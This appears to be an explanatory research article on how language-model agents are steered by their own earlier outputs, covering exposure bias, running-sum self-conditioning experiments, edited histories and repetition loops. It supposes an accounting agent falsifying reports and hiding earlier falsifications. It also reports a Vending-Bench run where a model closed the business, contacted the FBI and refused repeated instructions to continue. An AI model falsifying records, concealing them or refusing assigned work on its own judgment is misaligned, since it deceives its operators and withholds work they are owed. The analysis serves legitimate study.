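# How Language-Model Agents Are Steered by Their Own Earlier Outputs in Long Tasks

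## Why an agent's past outputs become part of its instructions

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text, chooses actions one at a time to finish a task. The actions are usually calls to tools, such as running a command, opening a web page, sending an email or placing a trade. Before each choice, the model reads a record of the task so far, and in a long task it wrote much of that record itself. The record affects what the model does next. Agents with mistakes in their record tend to make more mistakes, and agents that have started something harmful sometimes continue. The reason they continue is less clear. An agent may do so because more of the same usually follows such a record, or because it has a goal that the harmful action serves.

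### From tokens to actions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. For an input $X$ and an output of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, X)$$

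The context, shown to the right of the bar, is all the text that the model reads before it writes its next output. Even partway through a sentence, the context includes both the request and the tokens the model has already written.

An agent repeats this on a larger scale. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The surrounding program, or harness, sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with a final message or a tool call, such as a command to print a file. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the call and its result to the end of the text, and sends everything back. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, which saves computation and keeps everything the model wrote. The text can grow over hundreds of calls. When it passes a set length,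 the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

The standing instructions that a developer puts at the top, before any user has asked for anything, are the system prompt. The ordered record of the agent's actions and the results that came back is its trajectory; Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* counts the model's reasoning as part of it too. Usage of the word "turn" varies. Bolin applies it to the whole stretch from a user's message to the agent's closing answer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, mean a single exchange, in which the model receives input and produces an output, and this narrower sense suits experiments that change one output at a time. In these terms the next action is a draw from

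$$p(\text{action} \mid \text{system prompt},\ \text{user request},\ \text{history})$$

and the history consists of the agent's earlier outputs and their results.

An agent's earlier output can act on its next one much as an instruction would, because the model receives both as text in the same input. Developers don't intend this. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions, and Bolin lists the roles a message can have from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant, which is the model itself. But these roles also reach the model as text. OpenAI (2024), in an earlier edition of its Model Spec, gives an example in which a message from the model becomes a string with special markers for who wrote it and which tool should receive it. The model must therefore have learned in training whatever priority it gives the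 system prompt over its own old outputs.

Much of that learning happens in post-training, which follows the initial text-prediction stage and aims to make a model helpful, safe or good at tasks. Many current models produce thinking, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model's successful attempts earn a reward. Whether old thinking stays in the context depends on the harness. Codex sends it back in encrypted form next to the tool call that followed it, while other systems delete it after each turn.

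Models also pick up patterns without being trained on them. A model that reads three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word alone, will usually translate the fourth. This is called in-context learning: examples in the context change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. An agent's earlier actions also have the form of examples. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model making more errors after its own earlier errors. They suggest that self-conditioning and in-context learning both come from the tendency to produce the most likely completion of the context.

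Other people can also write in the model's position. A prefill is text that someone else places at the start of the model's reply, and according to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the response "will continue from where the Assistant message leaves off". Some products are phasing out prefills. A later edition, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, rules them out for models in extended thinking mode, and Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 and its successors do not support them. Developers can still supply finished assistant messages as earlier turns in a conversation.

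### Exposure bias and the square of the task length

Before language-model agents existed, researchers already worried that a model's own output could lead it into errors. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named this problem exposure bias. In ordinary training, a model predicts the next word of a text that a person wrote, and the preceding words are always the correct ones. Even if it predicts word five badly, it is given the true word five when it predicts word six. In use, the model continues from its own predictions, so after a bad one it may be continuing a kind of text that its training never contained.

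Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) described the same gap a few months earlier in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, and tried to close it by sometimes training the model on its own predictions. At each position, the model received either the true previous word or its own prediction of that word, chosen at random. It nearly always received the true word at first, and less often as training went on. On image captions, this raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human-written captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. A model that received only its own predictions throughout training scored 11.2.

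Ranzato and colleagues objected that under this scheme the target word stays the same whatever the model has written. If the reference sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", training pushes it to write "walk" again. Their method started with a conventionally trained model, let it write more and more of the sentence, and rewarded the finished result, which is a form of reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own text during training, exposure bias as described in 2015 may apply less well to today's heavily post-trained agents than it did to the captioning models of that time.

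How much the stumbling can cost is a question that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, had already taken up for imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. One of their tests was steering a car in a racing game. Suppose that the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations that the expert met. Over $T$ steps one would expect about $T\epsilon$ errors. The guarantee, which they take from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, is much weaker:

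$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the learner's total cost, $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, and the cost of any single step is at most 1. The square appears because the learner has $T$ chances to make a mistake, each with probability $\epsilon$, and each mistake can affect up to $T$ steps. For example, an expert driver who never leaves the road provides no examples of getting back onto it, so a learner that slides off at step 10 of 100 may do badly for the remaining 90.

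With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, independent errors would come to 0.1 per run, while the bound allows 10. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen that comes close to this worst case, giving about 4.7 mistakes for the same numbers. Their remedy is to let the learner act, have the expert label what it should have done in the situations it reached, and retrain on the enlarged data. The extra loss is then roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Where mistakes are easy to undo, $u$ is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

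The evidence conflicts on whether language models' errors accumulate anywhere near as fast as the square of the text's length. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, applied the bound to text by treating the context as the situation and the next token as the action. They had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue 20,000 openings from Wikipedia up to 512 tokens, and found that accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. The excess over a constant error rate was modest, at 61 percent when the model always took the most likely token and 39 percent when it sampled at random from its probabilities. In the worst case, the total would have been hundreds of times larger. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found a limited loss that did not grow with the length of the preceding text, and credited the models with some ability to recover.

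Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that when a learner only copies an expert, the reward it loses need not grow with the square of the task's length. If one set of parameters serves every step and training uses the logarithmic loss, as language-model training does, the reward lost by copying a deterministic expert grows only linearly with length. It need not grow at all if the total reward available stays fixed. Quadratic growth can return when the expert chooses partly at random, and human writing looks more like that case.

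Exposure bias also does not fully explain why an agent misbehaves. It concerns unfamiliar text, where a model performs badly because it has seen little like it. A file of fluent, well-formed, dishonest business reports is not unfamiliar in that way. A model that predicts text well would therefore continue it with another dishonest report.

### Two explanations for going on

An agent that keeps a company's accounts might have a system prompt telling it to keep reported profits high, and might have falsified four monthly reports before starting the fifth. The fifth could be false because another false report is the likely continuation of the first four (pattern continuation), or because the agent is pursuing high reported profits and a false report serves that goal (goal commitment). Sinha and colleagues draw a similar contrast for harmless arithmetic when they suggest that reinforcement learning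 may turn models "towards task success rather than continuing the context".

An experimenter can distinguish between the two explanations by replacing the four false reports with honest ones and leaving the system prompt unchanged. If the agent was continuing the pattern of its earlier reports, the fifth should be about as honest as a fresh agent's. If it was pursuing a goal, it should keep falsifying reports, because the system prompt still contains the reason for doing so.

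Another test would keep the false reports but change the goal, so that the system prompt asks only for accurate accounts. Pattern continuation predicts that the agent will still write a fifth false report, while goal commitment predicts that it will stop, because falsifying no longer serves its goal.

An agent with an honest record, or no record, may also come upon a chance to falsify. Pattern continuation gives no reason to expect harm here, as there is no harmful pattern to continue. If the agent takes the chance, and takes it more often when the goal favours it, goal commitment is the better account. (An agent that did so equally often with and without the goal would be awkward for both.)

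Both explanations could be true. A goal may produce the first false report, and the history may then lead to more after the goal has changed. A bad history and a bad goal may also have little effect separately but a large effect together. To test this, an experimenter has to run both kinds of history under both goals. Comparing only histories can show that the history matters, but not whether the goal does.

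To make testable predictions, the pattern-continuation explanation also has to be limited to the claim that an agent repeats the kind of thing its history already contains. Without that limit, the explanation is compatible with any behaviour. Even pursuing a stated goal could be described as the likely continuation of a text that states one, and in terms of the formula that description is true.

A harder complication is that the history contains evidence about what the people in charge want. If an agent has filed four false reports and nobody has complained, that is some evidence that they want such reports, or at least tolerate them. An agent that keeps filing them for this reason is inferring what its instructions are, which doesn't fit neatly into either explanation. An experimenter who removes the false reports from the history removes this evidence as well as the pattern.

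### Rewriting the past

Observing the accounting agent in an ordinary run would not show which explanation is right. The goal stays the same throughout, and the agent produced its history under that goal, so both explanations predict the fifth false report. Observing more runs does not help much, because the runs with many early falsifications may be those in which the agent had the strongest incentive to falsify, and that incentive would also explain the later falsifications. Plain errors pose a similar problem, since a run with many errors may simply have had a harder task. The context also grows as errors accumulate, and models can lose accuracy in long contexts regardless of what the contexts contain.

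The edited-history method breaks these links. Experimenters stop the task at a chosen point and replace the model's earlier outputs with others, keeping the task, the format and the number of turns the same. They then have the model produce its next action many times for each history, because outputs vary between attempts, and compare the results. Any difference beyond chance comes from the edit. Sinha and colleagues used this method on a running-sum task, where they set the share of wrong answers in the history.

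The agent loop makes it easy to change an agent's record of its past outputs. Codex, as Bolin explains, sends the full conversation with every request and doesn't rely on a copy stored on the server. Whoever writes the request can therefore decide what the record contains, and the model has no separate memory to check it against. Encrypted thinking is a partial exception, because an outsider can leave it out but would struggle to forge it.

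Editing an agent's earlier outputs creates other problems. The model might never have produced the inserted text, and it could react differently to that text than to its own. Tool results also have to match the new actions for the history to make sense. In tasks with consequences, edits can change the agent's incentives too. An agent with four false reports in its history has something to hide, since an honest fifth report might expose them. If it falsifies the fifth report and a copy with an honest history does not, it may be following the pattern of the earlier reports or lying to conceal them.

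## Errors that breed errors in a simple running sum

In the running-sum task that Sinha and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a model has nothing to plan, no facts to remember from training and no reason to answer wrongly. If mistakes in its record still lead to more mistakes, goal commitment can't be the cause, because a wrong total serves no goal. The task is therefore a useful place to start measuring the record's effect by itself.

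### One look-up and one addition

The model first receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it receives one or more of these words, and it has to look up their values, add them to its running total and reply with only the new total. In a sample conversation, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the first answer is 57. The next two words, "doubt" and "cable", are worth −64 and −32, which brings the total to −39.

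Sinha and colleagues chose this design to separate execution from planning. They suspected that models that failed at long puzzles often knew what to do but made mistakes while doing it, whereas other researchers had taken such failures as a sign that language models cannot reason. In the running sum, the model gets the plan from the words and the knowledge from the dictionary, so only the execution can go wrong.

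They measure accuracy in three ways. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model gets a given step (one look-up and one addition) right, starting from whatever total it had before. Turn accuracy applies the same test to a whole turn, which may contain several steps. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes up to a given point. If a model answers 60 instead of 57 on its first turn and then correctly subtracts 96 to reach −36, the second turn counts as correct for turn accuracy, but the run counts as a failure for task accuracy.

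With one word per turn, seven open models from the Qwen3 family (4 to 32 billion parameters) and the Gemma3 family (4 to 27 billion) answered without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right nearly every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

Models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they received each number directly and added it to their own last total, and faster when they also had to look the number up.

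### What a constant error rate predicts

Long tasks fail more often than short ones even if nothing goes wrong with the model along the way. Suppose that it gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and that it never recovers from a mistake. The chance of completing $H$ steps without a mistake is then $p^H$. To find the length at which this chance has fallen to some level $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms of both sides, which gives $H \ln p = \ln s$ and therefore

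$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

rounded up to a whole step. Sinha and colleagues call this the horizon length and usually set $s$ at 0.5. For a model that is right 99 percent of the time, $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99$ is $-0.6931 / -0.01005$, or 69 steps. For one that is right 99.9 percent of the time it is 693. On a short test the two models would look almost the same, and Sinha and colleagues conclude that such tests can make progress seem slower than it is. The formula also shows how much depends on the level of success that a user needs. The 99 percent model drops below a 90 percent chance of a clean run at step 11.

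In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recommend using $p^n$ as a null model, a prediction of how often an agent would succeed at long tasks if their length made no single step harder. An agent that completes each of four separate repairs 80 percent of the time should complete all four about 41 percent of the time. If it completes all four only 10 percent of the time, something besides the number of repairs is lowering its success rate, perhaps harder individual steps or interference from its accumulated history.

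Real models fit the null model better than one might expect. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on four kinds of task, and the geometric curve $p^H$ fitted success best in 28 of the 36 combinations. Within the long runs, however, accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. (Some of the paper's figures need caution. From a per-step reliability of 0.61, Mittal projects 42 percent success at eight steps, where the formula gives about 2 percent.)

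Task accuracy counts a run as failed from its first mistake, so a curve that assumes a constant error rate can fit it even when the error rate is rising. The model's own errors cannot make the first mistake more likely, because none come before it. They can only lower accuracy on later turns, in runs that have already failed. The 15-turn horizon of Qwen3-32B is therefore not evidence of self-conditioning, and curing self-conditioning would not lengthen it. Self-conditioning matters when work still has value after a mistake, as in bookkeeping, where one bad entry can be corrected but fifty may mean starting again.

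### Wrong totals in the history

Sinha and colleagues found that turn accuracy fell as their runs went on. The growing length of the context could explain this, as could the mistakes accumulating in it. To separate the two, they edited the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, a drop in accuracy from turn 1 would show the effect of length. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises would be due to the content of the history, since its length stays the same.

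The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models lost accuracy in both ways. The larger the model, the less it lost to length. Sinha and colleagues also tested three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, again without thinking. After 100 turns of correct answers these were still nearly perfect, so length had almost stopped mattering. But their accuracy kept falling as the share of wrong answers in the history went up. (Cost limited the tests of such large models to between 20 and 50 runs each, so the existence of the effect is better established than its size.)

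Larger models are usually more reliable, but greater size doesn't help here. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at in-context learning, and so are also better at picking up a pattern of wrong answers. The prompt for the task relies on the same ability, since it contains worked examples that show the model what to do. The model's earlier wrong answers act as additional examples, but incorrect ones.

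It is less clear what pattern the models picked up. Every turn has a new correct answer, so they cannot have been copying a particular wrong number. Sinha and colleagues describe a drift towards a personality that makes errors. The models might also have inferred that the rule in this conversation was something other than plain addition, as a person might after seeing a hundred wrong totals. The results fit either explanation, but they do show that a model can pick up a pattern as general as "the answers here are wrong" from the conversation history, when nothing in its instructions favours wrong answers.

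The test also does not show whether it matters who wrote the mistakes. The wrong totals always appeared in the model's own turns, and Sinha and colleagues did not compare them with the same totals in a user message. There is some reason to expect a difference, since *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which models that predate long reasoning caught an error more often when it appeared as the user's than as their own.

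Task length still matters for small models. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step bookkeeping task, again without thinking, that required it to notice repeated codes. To rule out self-conditioning, Serval looked only at steps that followed an entirely correct record. The error rate for spotting repeats still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps before step 200 to 5 in 385 after it, and a run on a second machine gave much the same result. The error counts are small, however, and the task also got harder, because codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier could only come up late.

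### How far the feedback could go

Experiments with edited histories measure only how past errors affect the next one. In an ordinary run, that next error then becomes part of the history and affects the one after it. A simple model illustrates where this might lead, using numbers that do not come from any experiment.

Suppose that the error rate on each turn is $a + bf$, where $f$ is the share of past answers that were wrong, $a$ is the error rate with a clean record, and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. If the process settles down, the share of past errors and the current error rate must be equal. Calling both of them $x$ gives $x = a + bx$, and so

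$$x = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

With $a$ at 2 percent and $b$ at 0.5, the error rate settles at 4 percent. With $b$ at 0.9, it settles at 20 percent, ten times the rate of a model with a clean record. If $b$ reached 1, the error rate would keep rising until nearly every answer was wrong.

Strong feedback takes a long time to have its full effect because each new error is averaged with a growing number of earlier answers. The table gives the expected error rates for a run that starts with no history.

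| Feedback $b$ | Turn 1 | Turn 100 | Turn 1,000 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 9.4% | 11.6% | 20% |

A test that stopped at turn 100 would find less than half of the eventual damage in the last row. Real models may not follow a straight line. Errors might have no effect until there are enough of them to reach some threshold, or recent errors might count for more than old ones.

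### Why thinking models stay steady

Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3 models in thinking mode and found no self-conditioning. Accuracy at turn 100 was stable regardless of how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

They offer two explanations. First, as mentioned earlier, reinforcement learning may have made the Qwen3 models less inclined to continue their context. Second, the harness deleted the model's thinking after every turn. With no old reasoning to continue, the model had to think about each new turn afresh, which may have greatly reduced the influence of earlier mistakes. The thinking models had both the training and the deletion, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

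Models that aren't trained to reason before answering will still do so if the prompt asks them to, which is known as chain-of-thought prompting. Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma3, adding the line "Think step by step before answering." When they deleted the old reasoning from the history, as the harness does for thinking models, Gemma3 stopped reasoning after a few turns. This was a different kind of self-conditioning. The instruction to think was still in the prompt, but the history now contained only bare answers, and Gemma3 followed that pattern instead.

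When they left the reasoning in and generated flawed reasoning to match the wrong answers, Gemma3 still self-conditioned, so writing out the steps is not enough by itself to prevent this. This result fits both explanations, because Gemma3 lacked the training and also kept its old reasoning. A better test would leave a thinking model's old thinking in the context, mistakes included. If accuracy held up, training would be the more likely cause. The answer would matter for agents such as Codex, which sends old thinking back to the model during a task and so would lose any protection that comes from deleting it.

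Evidence from much smaller models shows that post-training can weaken the pull of the record. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, studied what happens when a model's move fails in Sokoban, Connect Four or Othello and the harness writes the failed move and an error message into the context. He compared the log-probability of the same move before and after:

$$G = \log \pi(\text{move} \mid \text{context}) - \log \pi(\text{move} \mid \text{context} + \text{record of failure})$$

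A positive $G$ means that the model has become less likely to repeat the failed move, which is the desired result. Across eight models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, $G$ averaged −1.38 per token, so each token of the failed move became about four times as likely. Almost all of the change came from having the move in the context, and the message that it had failed made hardly any difference. The effect varied a lot between models. Four of the eight showed it clearly, and one, Llama-3.2-1B, showed the opposite.

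Gumaan then followed OLMo 2 1B, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The effect was already present after the initial text-prediction stage. Most of it disappeared during direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. This training reduced the influence of the record without deleting old reasoning. However, it was not reinforcement learning on task success, and repeating a failed move is a narrower fault than getting sums wrong more often.

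There may also be a more ordinary reason for the steadiness of the Qwen3 models. On inspecting their thinking, Sinha and colleagues found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. The user's messages still contain every word from every turn, so a model with room to reason could add up all the values from the beginning and ignore its reported totals. In that case the wrong totals would never have entered the calculation. (Strictly, turn accuracy would count a return to the true total as a wrong update. Either the models seldom did this, or the scoring allowed for it.)

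Thinking also greatly increased how many values a model could add in a single turn. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not reliably add more than six. With thinking, GPT-5 managed 2,176 at a success rate of at least 80 percent, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432 and Grok 4 with 384. These results don't measure self-conditioning between turns, because a single-turn task has no earlier answers.

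### Shorter histories and second checks

If the history causes the errors, showing the model less of it could help. Sinha and colleagues tested this on Gemma3 12B with a sliding window that kept only the most recent turns in the context. The model stayed accurate for longer with smaller windows. The running sum suits this remedy unusually well because each answer depends only on the last total and the new word.

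The improvement is weaker evidence about self-conditioning than it looks, because a small window shortens the context as well as removing old mistakes. Gemma3 12B loses accuracy in long contexts even when every answer in them is right. In the simple feedback model above, a window would not help, because errors would make up the same share of a short record as of a long one. The error rate would just settle sooner. So if windows help, either the number of past errors matters as well as their share, or some of the benefit comes from the shorter context.

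Mittal found the reverse. He compared runs where the model received the full history with runs where it received only a carried-over state and a window of recent turns. The log-odds of success fell by 0.69 for each doubling of task length with the shortened history, compared with 0.44 with the full history. His tasks included tracking several account balances at once and following a variable through distracting material, where the model may still need something from an old turn. Mittal suggests that shortening the history removed the model's own earlier work, which it was relying on. The two results are compatible if a window helps only when it contains everything the model still needs.

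In ordinary conversation, too, a model's old answers are sometimes a burden. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports an analysis of 150 real conversations, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 looked for places where an earlier reply had distorted a later one. It found them in roughly 14 percent of turns. In one, settings from code for one charting method turned up in code for another. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) puts the problem as an inequality. If $U$ is everything the user has written and $A$ is everything the model has replied, then on average

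$$p(\text{correct} \mid U, A) < p(\text{correct} \mid U)$$

It attributes this to each reply containing the model's understanding of the task at that moment, which may be out of date once the user has explained more. The inequality could also hold in the running sum, where the user's messages are enough to work out every total, but it could hardly hold for a long report that the model is halfway through writing.

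A developer who wants to keep the history might instead ask the model to check it. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their last total at each turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma3 with chain-of-thought prompting did better at first, but the checks used so many tokens that its context filled sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing. They often failed at the checking and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while recalculating. They also did not self-condition, so the checks had little to repair.

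Taking a majority vote among several answers to the same turn helped only slightly. If the history causes the errors, a small gain is expected, because every answer is based on the same history.

### Passing on a wrong number

A mistake in the model's history can do harm without making the model any more error-prone. In Serval's bookkeeping task, every reply began with a count of the records so far. Without intervention, Qwen3-8B made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one count in the model's history, somewhere after step 100, to 10 more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later.

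In these runs the model added one each time, so it made no further mistakes by the standard of turn accuracy. Its later values were wrong because it had inherited a wrong one, whereas the models in the running sum, after seeing earlier errors, became worse at updating whatever value they had. Serval sees no contradiction between his steady counter and the failing sums of Sinha and colleagues. Their task needs a look-up and a two-digit addition at every turn, while his counter only goes up by one.

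Before running this test, Serval had committed to labelling a result like this one "pattern continuation supported", but he later warned that the label was too strong. The model might have been continuing a pattern, but it might also have treated the last count as correct, or followed a rule of adding one to it, as it was more or less instructed to do. The task requires carrying a number forward, and doing so counts as a fault here only because someone tampered with the number.

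Stating the correct count was an effective remedy. When a line giving the last correct count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. A single reminder, given just after the first error, was less reliable. Serval tested this by inserting irrelevant text before each message to disrupt the counter. Of the 15 runs in which the counter failed, 5 never returned to the correct count, and another 4 recovered for a while and then went wrong again. With a reminder at every step, none of the 20 runs failed. But whoever gives the reminder has to know the correct count, and an agent's developer often won't.

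### When the error is also in the world

In the running sum, correcting the history fully fixes an error, because the total exists nowhere else. An agent with tools also changes files, databases and accounts, and editing its history does not undo those changes. Pakhomov and colleagues raise this objection to Sinha and colleagues' test, noting that it had no environment.

Their own experiment used a benchmark in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by querying tools and committing a value to each square. They stopped 319 runs after the agent had committed a wrong value, edited the history but not the grid, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They then measured what share of the next few unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, ended up correct.

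With the history unedited, the models got 50 percent of these squares right. They got 44 percent right when the history was edited to show the agent committing the correct value, though the grid still held the error. A truthful note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised the score to 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for an uninformative note of the same length. Both edits contained the right answer, so a model that simply copied the values it could see should have done well with either.

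One likely reason for the harm is that the models used the record as a list of what remained to be done and did not return to a square marked as finished. This cannot explain all of the harm, because more of the loss fell on other squares than on the falsified one, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that. The two edits also differed in source as well as truth. The helpful one was a message from the user and the harmful one was the agent's own action, so some of the gap may come from who appeared to be speaking.

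In a second experiment, agents worked with everyday applications backed by a database. Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether a particular change to the database had really happened and whether the record reported success or failure. When the change had not happened, agents completed 28 percent of tasks if the record reported success, compared with 45 percent if it reported failure. When the change had happened, they completed 49 percent if the record reported success and 38 percent if it reported failure.

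Deleting a failure from the context can backfire even when the failure had no lasting effects. Gumaan found that removing a failed move and letting the model try again from a clean context was the worst of the remedies he tested for repetition. A model that always picks its most likely move will pick the same one again when it reads the same context. Keeping the failure in the context made such moves less likely, although the models still repeated 38 percent of them. But keeping it was harmful for moves that a model would never have chosen on its own, because models played 22 percent of those moves after seeing them fail.

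When experimenters edit the history of an agent that uses tools, they have to make the old tool results in the record match the new actions and also undo what the old actions did to the files or database. Otherwise, the agent's next action may be a response to the contradiction between the record and the files or database.

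## Agents that repeat themselves in long runs

Unlike a model computing a running sum, an agent in a full task has to choose its next step, deal with unexpected results and keep track of what it has tried. Agents sometimes get stuck and search the same places again or repeatedly announce the same tool call. Self-conditioning could explain this, but an agent may also repeat itself because it has lost information or believes something false, or because the task is too hard for it.

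### How a model copies earlier text

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism that lets a model repeat a sequence after seeing it only once. It uses two attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the context is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", these heads make the model more likely to predict "sat" next.

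The first head, in an early layer of the network, labels every token with the token before it, so the first "sat" carries the label "cat". The second head, in a later layer, is the induction head. At the second "cat", it matches "cat" against these labels and finds the first "sat". It then copies "sat" to the output, making it more probable as the next word. Once the model has written "sat", the same process makes "on" more probable, and this repeats to the end of the sentence. The mechanism works equally well on random tokens, so it doesn't depend on what the words mean.

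Literal copying can't explain the errors in the running sum. Olsson and colleagues propose that similar heads also complete looser patterns, where the earlier text only resembles the current text, and that these heads account for most in-context learning. Removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later test in which models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance when their induction heads were switched off. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters kept some of its ability without its induction heads.

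Induction heads are probably not the only source of repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compares them with individual neurons that respond to repeated text. The heads and neurons tended to occur in the same layers in Gemma-2B, but not in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), disabling the top 3 percent of induction heads sharply reduced repetitive output, but disabling more brought repetition back.

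### Why one repetition leads to another

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how a sentence's probability changes as it repeats. They wrote the repetitions into the context themselves, much as in an edited-history experiment. For the sentence "I love oranges", they compared the probability of the last word with and without an earlier copy of the sentence, and typically found that

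$$P(\text{oranges} \mid \text{I love oranges. I love}) > P(\text{oranges} \mid \text{I love})$$

Xu and colleagues took 3,000 sentences, 1,000 each from books, Wikipedia and strings of random words, repeated each one 100 times, and measured how the probability of its tokens changed. After one earlier copy, more than 90 percent of the tokens became more probable. Their probability kept rising with further copies before levelling off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect.

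Sentences that started out more probable also rose in probability faster. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model's own sentences start out probable and are therefore especially likely to cause a loop. Choosing tokens at random, according to the model's probabilities, reduces the risk.

The model in this experiment had 750 million parameters and had learned only from Wikipedia articles, whose writers almost never repeat a whole sentence. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes an unresolved dispute about the source of the tendency to repeat. Some researchers blame repetition in the training text, while others see the tendency as a property of the trained network.

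Training can weaken the effect, however. Xu and colleagues trained their model further on artificially repeated sentences, with this penalty for each token:

$$-\log\left(1-\left|P_n-\lambda P_{n-1}\right|\right)$$

Here $P_n$ is the token's probability in the $n$th repetition, and $\lambda$ is a number the experimenters choose. The penalty is smallest when $P_n = \lambda P_{n-1}$, so setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 would teach the model to halve the probability with each repetition. After this training, the model repeated itself much less and predicted ordinary text as well as before.

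An agent's context can easily take the form that causes such loops. If an action fails and the agent retries it, the context soon contains several copies of the same error message, each followed by the same action. The next copy of the message then makes that action more likely.

### Stuck in a game and in a vending business

In March 2025 Joel Zhang, an independent developer, set up Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon Blue. The model finished the game in 813 hours, then in 406.5 hours in a second run, when the harness no longer changed during play. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, includes the anecdotal observation that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans.

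*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to order goods by email, set prices and collect the cash, while a second agent did the physical work, such as filling the machine. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

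Many of the collapses began when the agent mistakenly assumed that its goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date it had been emailed. They could arrive later that day. The second agent then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine, and the first agent tried to solve a problem that would have gone away if it had waited.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the simulation continued to charge the daily fee, the model wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. The harness kept sending the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools." The model repeatedly refused, saying the business no longer existed, and its last reply was blank.

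Here the instructions and the original goal both gave the model reason to continue. The only reasons to stop were in its own earlier messages. This is evidence that an agent's earlier messages can outweigh its instructions, but it doesn't show how. The model may have been repeating its refusals, or it may have actually concluded that there was no business left to run.

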